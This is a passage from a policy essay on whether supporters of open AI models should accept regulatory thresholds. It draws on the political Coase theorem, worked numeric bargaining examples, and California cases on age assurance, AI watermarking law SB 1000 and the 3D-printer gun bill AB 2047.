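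Both sides can cite the history of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress passed it in 1917 for the war against Germany. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace. Opponents of a threshold can argue that creating an AI agency would likewise give a future president a power to use for purposes it wasn't meant for.

But Congress approved the bank closure three days later, in a bill it passed in a single day. Without the 1917 act, Roosevelt would probably still have got the power within a week. Similarly, having no AI rule would give open models little protection if Congress were frightened enough to ban them.

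It is less clear that an earlier, moderate rule would make the response to a crisis milder. Officials might use the procedure they already had, with its hearings and deadlines, instead of inventing a harsher one. But they might also expand the existing rule, as Congress did in 2001 when Section 215 of the Patriot Act widened the FBI's power to obtain business records.

The ratchet is not inevitable either, as the history of encryption and genetic engineering shows.

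### Why both sides may reject a deal they would like

Safety advocates cannot rely on a bargain either. If they agreed to leave most open models alone in return for compulsory testing of the most capable ones, a later president could drop the testing and keep the exemption. Political pressure can change direction quickly. WilmerHale reports that in late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which new AI bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation.

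The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), explains why such bargains fail. Under the ordinary Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. A factory and its neighbours, for example, could agree on a payment for cleaner air and go to court if either side cheated. In politics, the government may be the side that breaks the agreement, and no outside body can force it to comply. Each group may therefore hold on to a wasteful policy because it cannot trust what would replace it.

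Suppose a deal on testing and open release would be worth 50 to each side if it lasted. If they fight over every bill instead, each side gets 40, after allowing for campaign costs and the risk of losing. If a later government breaks the deal, the side it favours gets 55 and the other gets 5. The losing side gets so little because it planned around the deal. Developers may have spent their money on open models, or advocates may have stopped campaigning for anything stricter.

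If a breach is equally likely to favour either side, it is worth 30 to each on average. The deal is then better than fighting only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of lasting. At a 40 per cent chance, the deal is worth 38 to each side, so both refuse it, although both would prefer a lasting deal to a fight.

Distrust lowers the deal's value further. If the deal has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, it is worth 42 to a side that thinks a breach could favour either side, but only 32 to a side that expects every breach to hurt it. Supporters of open models tend to remember restrictions that spread, while safety advocates tend to remember rules that politicians abandoned. Both could therefore refuse the deal even if neither is hostile to what the other wants.

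Volokh describes a related problem, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency, in which people oppose a moderate policy they like because they fear what will follow. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests that legislators can sometimes avoid this by combining proposals from both sides. An AI bill could pair mandatory testing with compensation for developers whose harmless models the government later restricts, and make both parts expire together. A later Congress could still separate the two parts, but it would have to do so openly.

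Some experimental evidence supports strengthening commitments, even imperfectly. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when one player could make stronger commitments than the other. But politics has no equivalent of the experimenter who enforces the rules of a laboratory game.

### What developers won and lost in California

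Supporters of open models can also help write a rule. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a case where this worked. In 2025 California passed the Digital Age Assurance Act, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, often without any central user accounts. The act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to a larger product.

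Open-source organisations and developers objected, and the legislature amended the law through a second bill, AB 1856. The bill specified that the law covers complete consumer applications and operating systems, not the software components inside them. It also excluded from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Slater adds that Colorado took a similar approach. According to CyberInsider (2026), Buffy Wicks wrote both the original act and the correction, and nobody in either chamber voted against the final version.

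The developers had to keep following the bill after they won their exemption. The May version would have extended the age rules to web browsers and websites, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out. The Assembly passed that version 68 to 1. A Senate committee later removed the extension, and EFF dropped its opposition. Slater concludes that this kind of work takes technical and legal expertise that many small projects lack.

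The AI Transparency Act gave developers a more mixed result. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and it required providers to revoke the licence of any customer they knew had removed the hidden marks. Open-source licences are normally irrevocable, so GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked for a change, and they largely got it. Under SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, a provider can notify the customer instead of cancelling the licence, and has no duty to monitor what customers do.

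But SB 1000 also deleted the million-user threshold, which had been in force for less than two months. The law now applies to anyone who makes a publicly accessible generator in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) listed the threshold's removal once among "various minor adjustments" and again among the bill's major changes. The committee had no opposition on file, and GitHub's post about the coalition's letter did not mention the threshold.

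This is close to what supporters of open models fear, because a limit that protected small developers disappeared while their allies were negotiating something else. But the new law also eased some duties. For example, providers may rely on another company's checking tool and no longer have to offer visible labels.

The clearest failure was over California's AB 2047, which requires 3D printer manufacturers to stop their machines from printing guns. Mir and Braun (2026), in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, wrote that the Assembly had ignored EFF's warnings that this would be impossible to implement, and that its amendments had only made the bill more confusing. The bill still passed, 30 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 18 in the Assembly, according to Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*.

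Critics won some concessions. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing printers are exempt and that the main duty cannot start until ASTM, a standards organisation, has acted. The detection software might still mistake ordinary machine parts for pieces of a gun. The legislature passed the restriction first and left others to work out how a printer should recognise a gun. An AI law could similarly leave others to work out what "dangerous" means.

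The two cases differ in how much an exemption would weaken the law. Most children use commercial operating systems, so exempting Linux hardly weakened the age rules. Exempting printers that cannot recognise a gun would have defeated the purpose of AB 2047. An open model that might help someone make a biological weapon is more like those printers than like Linux. An exemption based on its licence would exempt the models that safety advocates worry about, so developers should expect a harder negotiation than the one over Linux.

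### When refusal is the better choice

A supporter of open models can compare the two options roughly like this. Refusing the rule is better if

r × L > H + c × (K₀ − K₁)

Here r is the amount by which the rule raises the chance of later over-restriction in ordinary times, and L is the loss from that over-restriction. H is the expected harm the rule prevents. The chance of a crisis is c. K₀ is the loss from the crisis law Congress would pass if no rule existed, and K₁ is the loss from the one it would pass if the rule were already in place.

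Suppose L, the loss from over-restriction, is 100, and the rule raises the chance of over-restriction from 20 to 30 per cent, which adds an expected loss of 10. The rule also prevents 4 in expected harm. There is a one-in-five chance of a crisis, in which Congress would pass a law causing a loss of 150 if there were no existing rule and 100 if there were one. The rule therefore avoids another 10 in expected losses, for a total benefit of 14, and supporters of open models should accept it. If it raised the chance of over-restriction by 15 points, the added expected loss would be 15 and they should refuse.

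The crisis term matters most, and nobody knows whether it is positive. If Congress treated the existing rule as a first draft and passed a law that caused a loss of 170, the rule would add 4 to the expected loss instead of reducing it by 10. This increase would cancel out the harm the rule prevented, so any extra risk of over-restriction would justify refusing the rule. Companies may also reach a different answer from the public, because an open-model business bears much of L, while most of the people H would hurt have no connection to it.

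This comparison gives little support to opposing every threshold, because r depends so much on what the rule allows. A law like SB 53 creates no power to block a release, so a later legislature would still have to create most of what a ban requires. A licensing agency that can define "dangerous" for itself would already have it. Supporters of open models have good reason to fight such an agency, even if they trust everyone asking for it.
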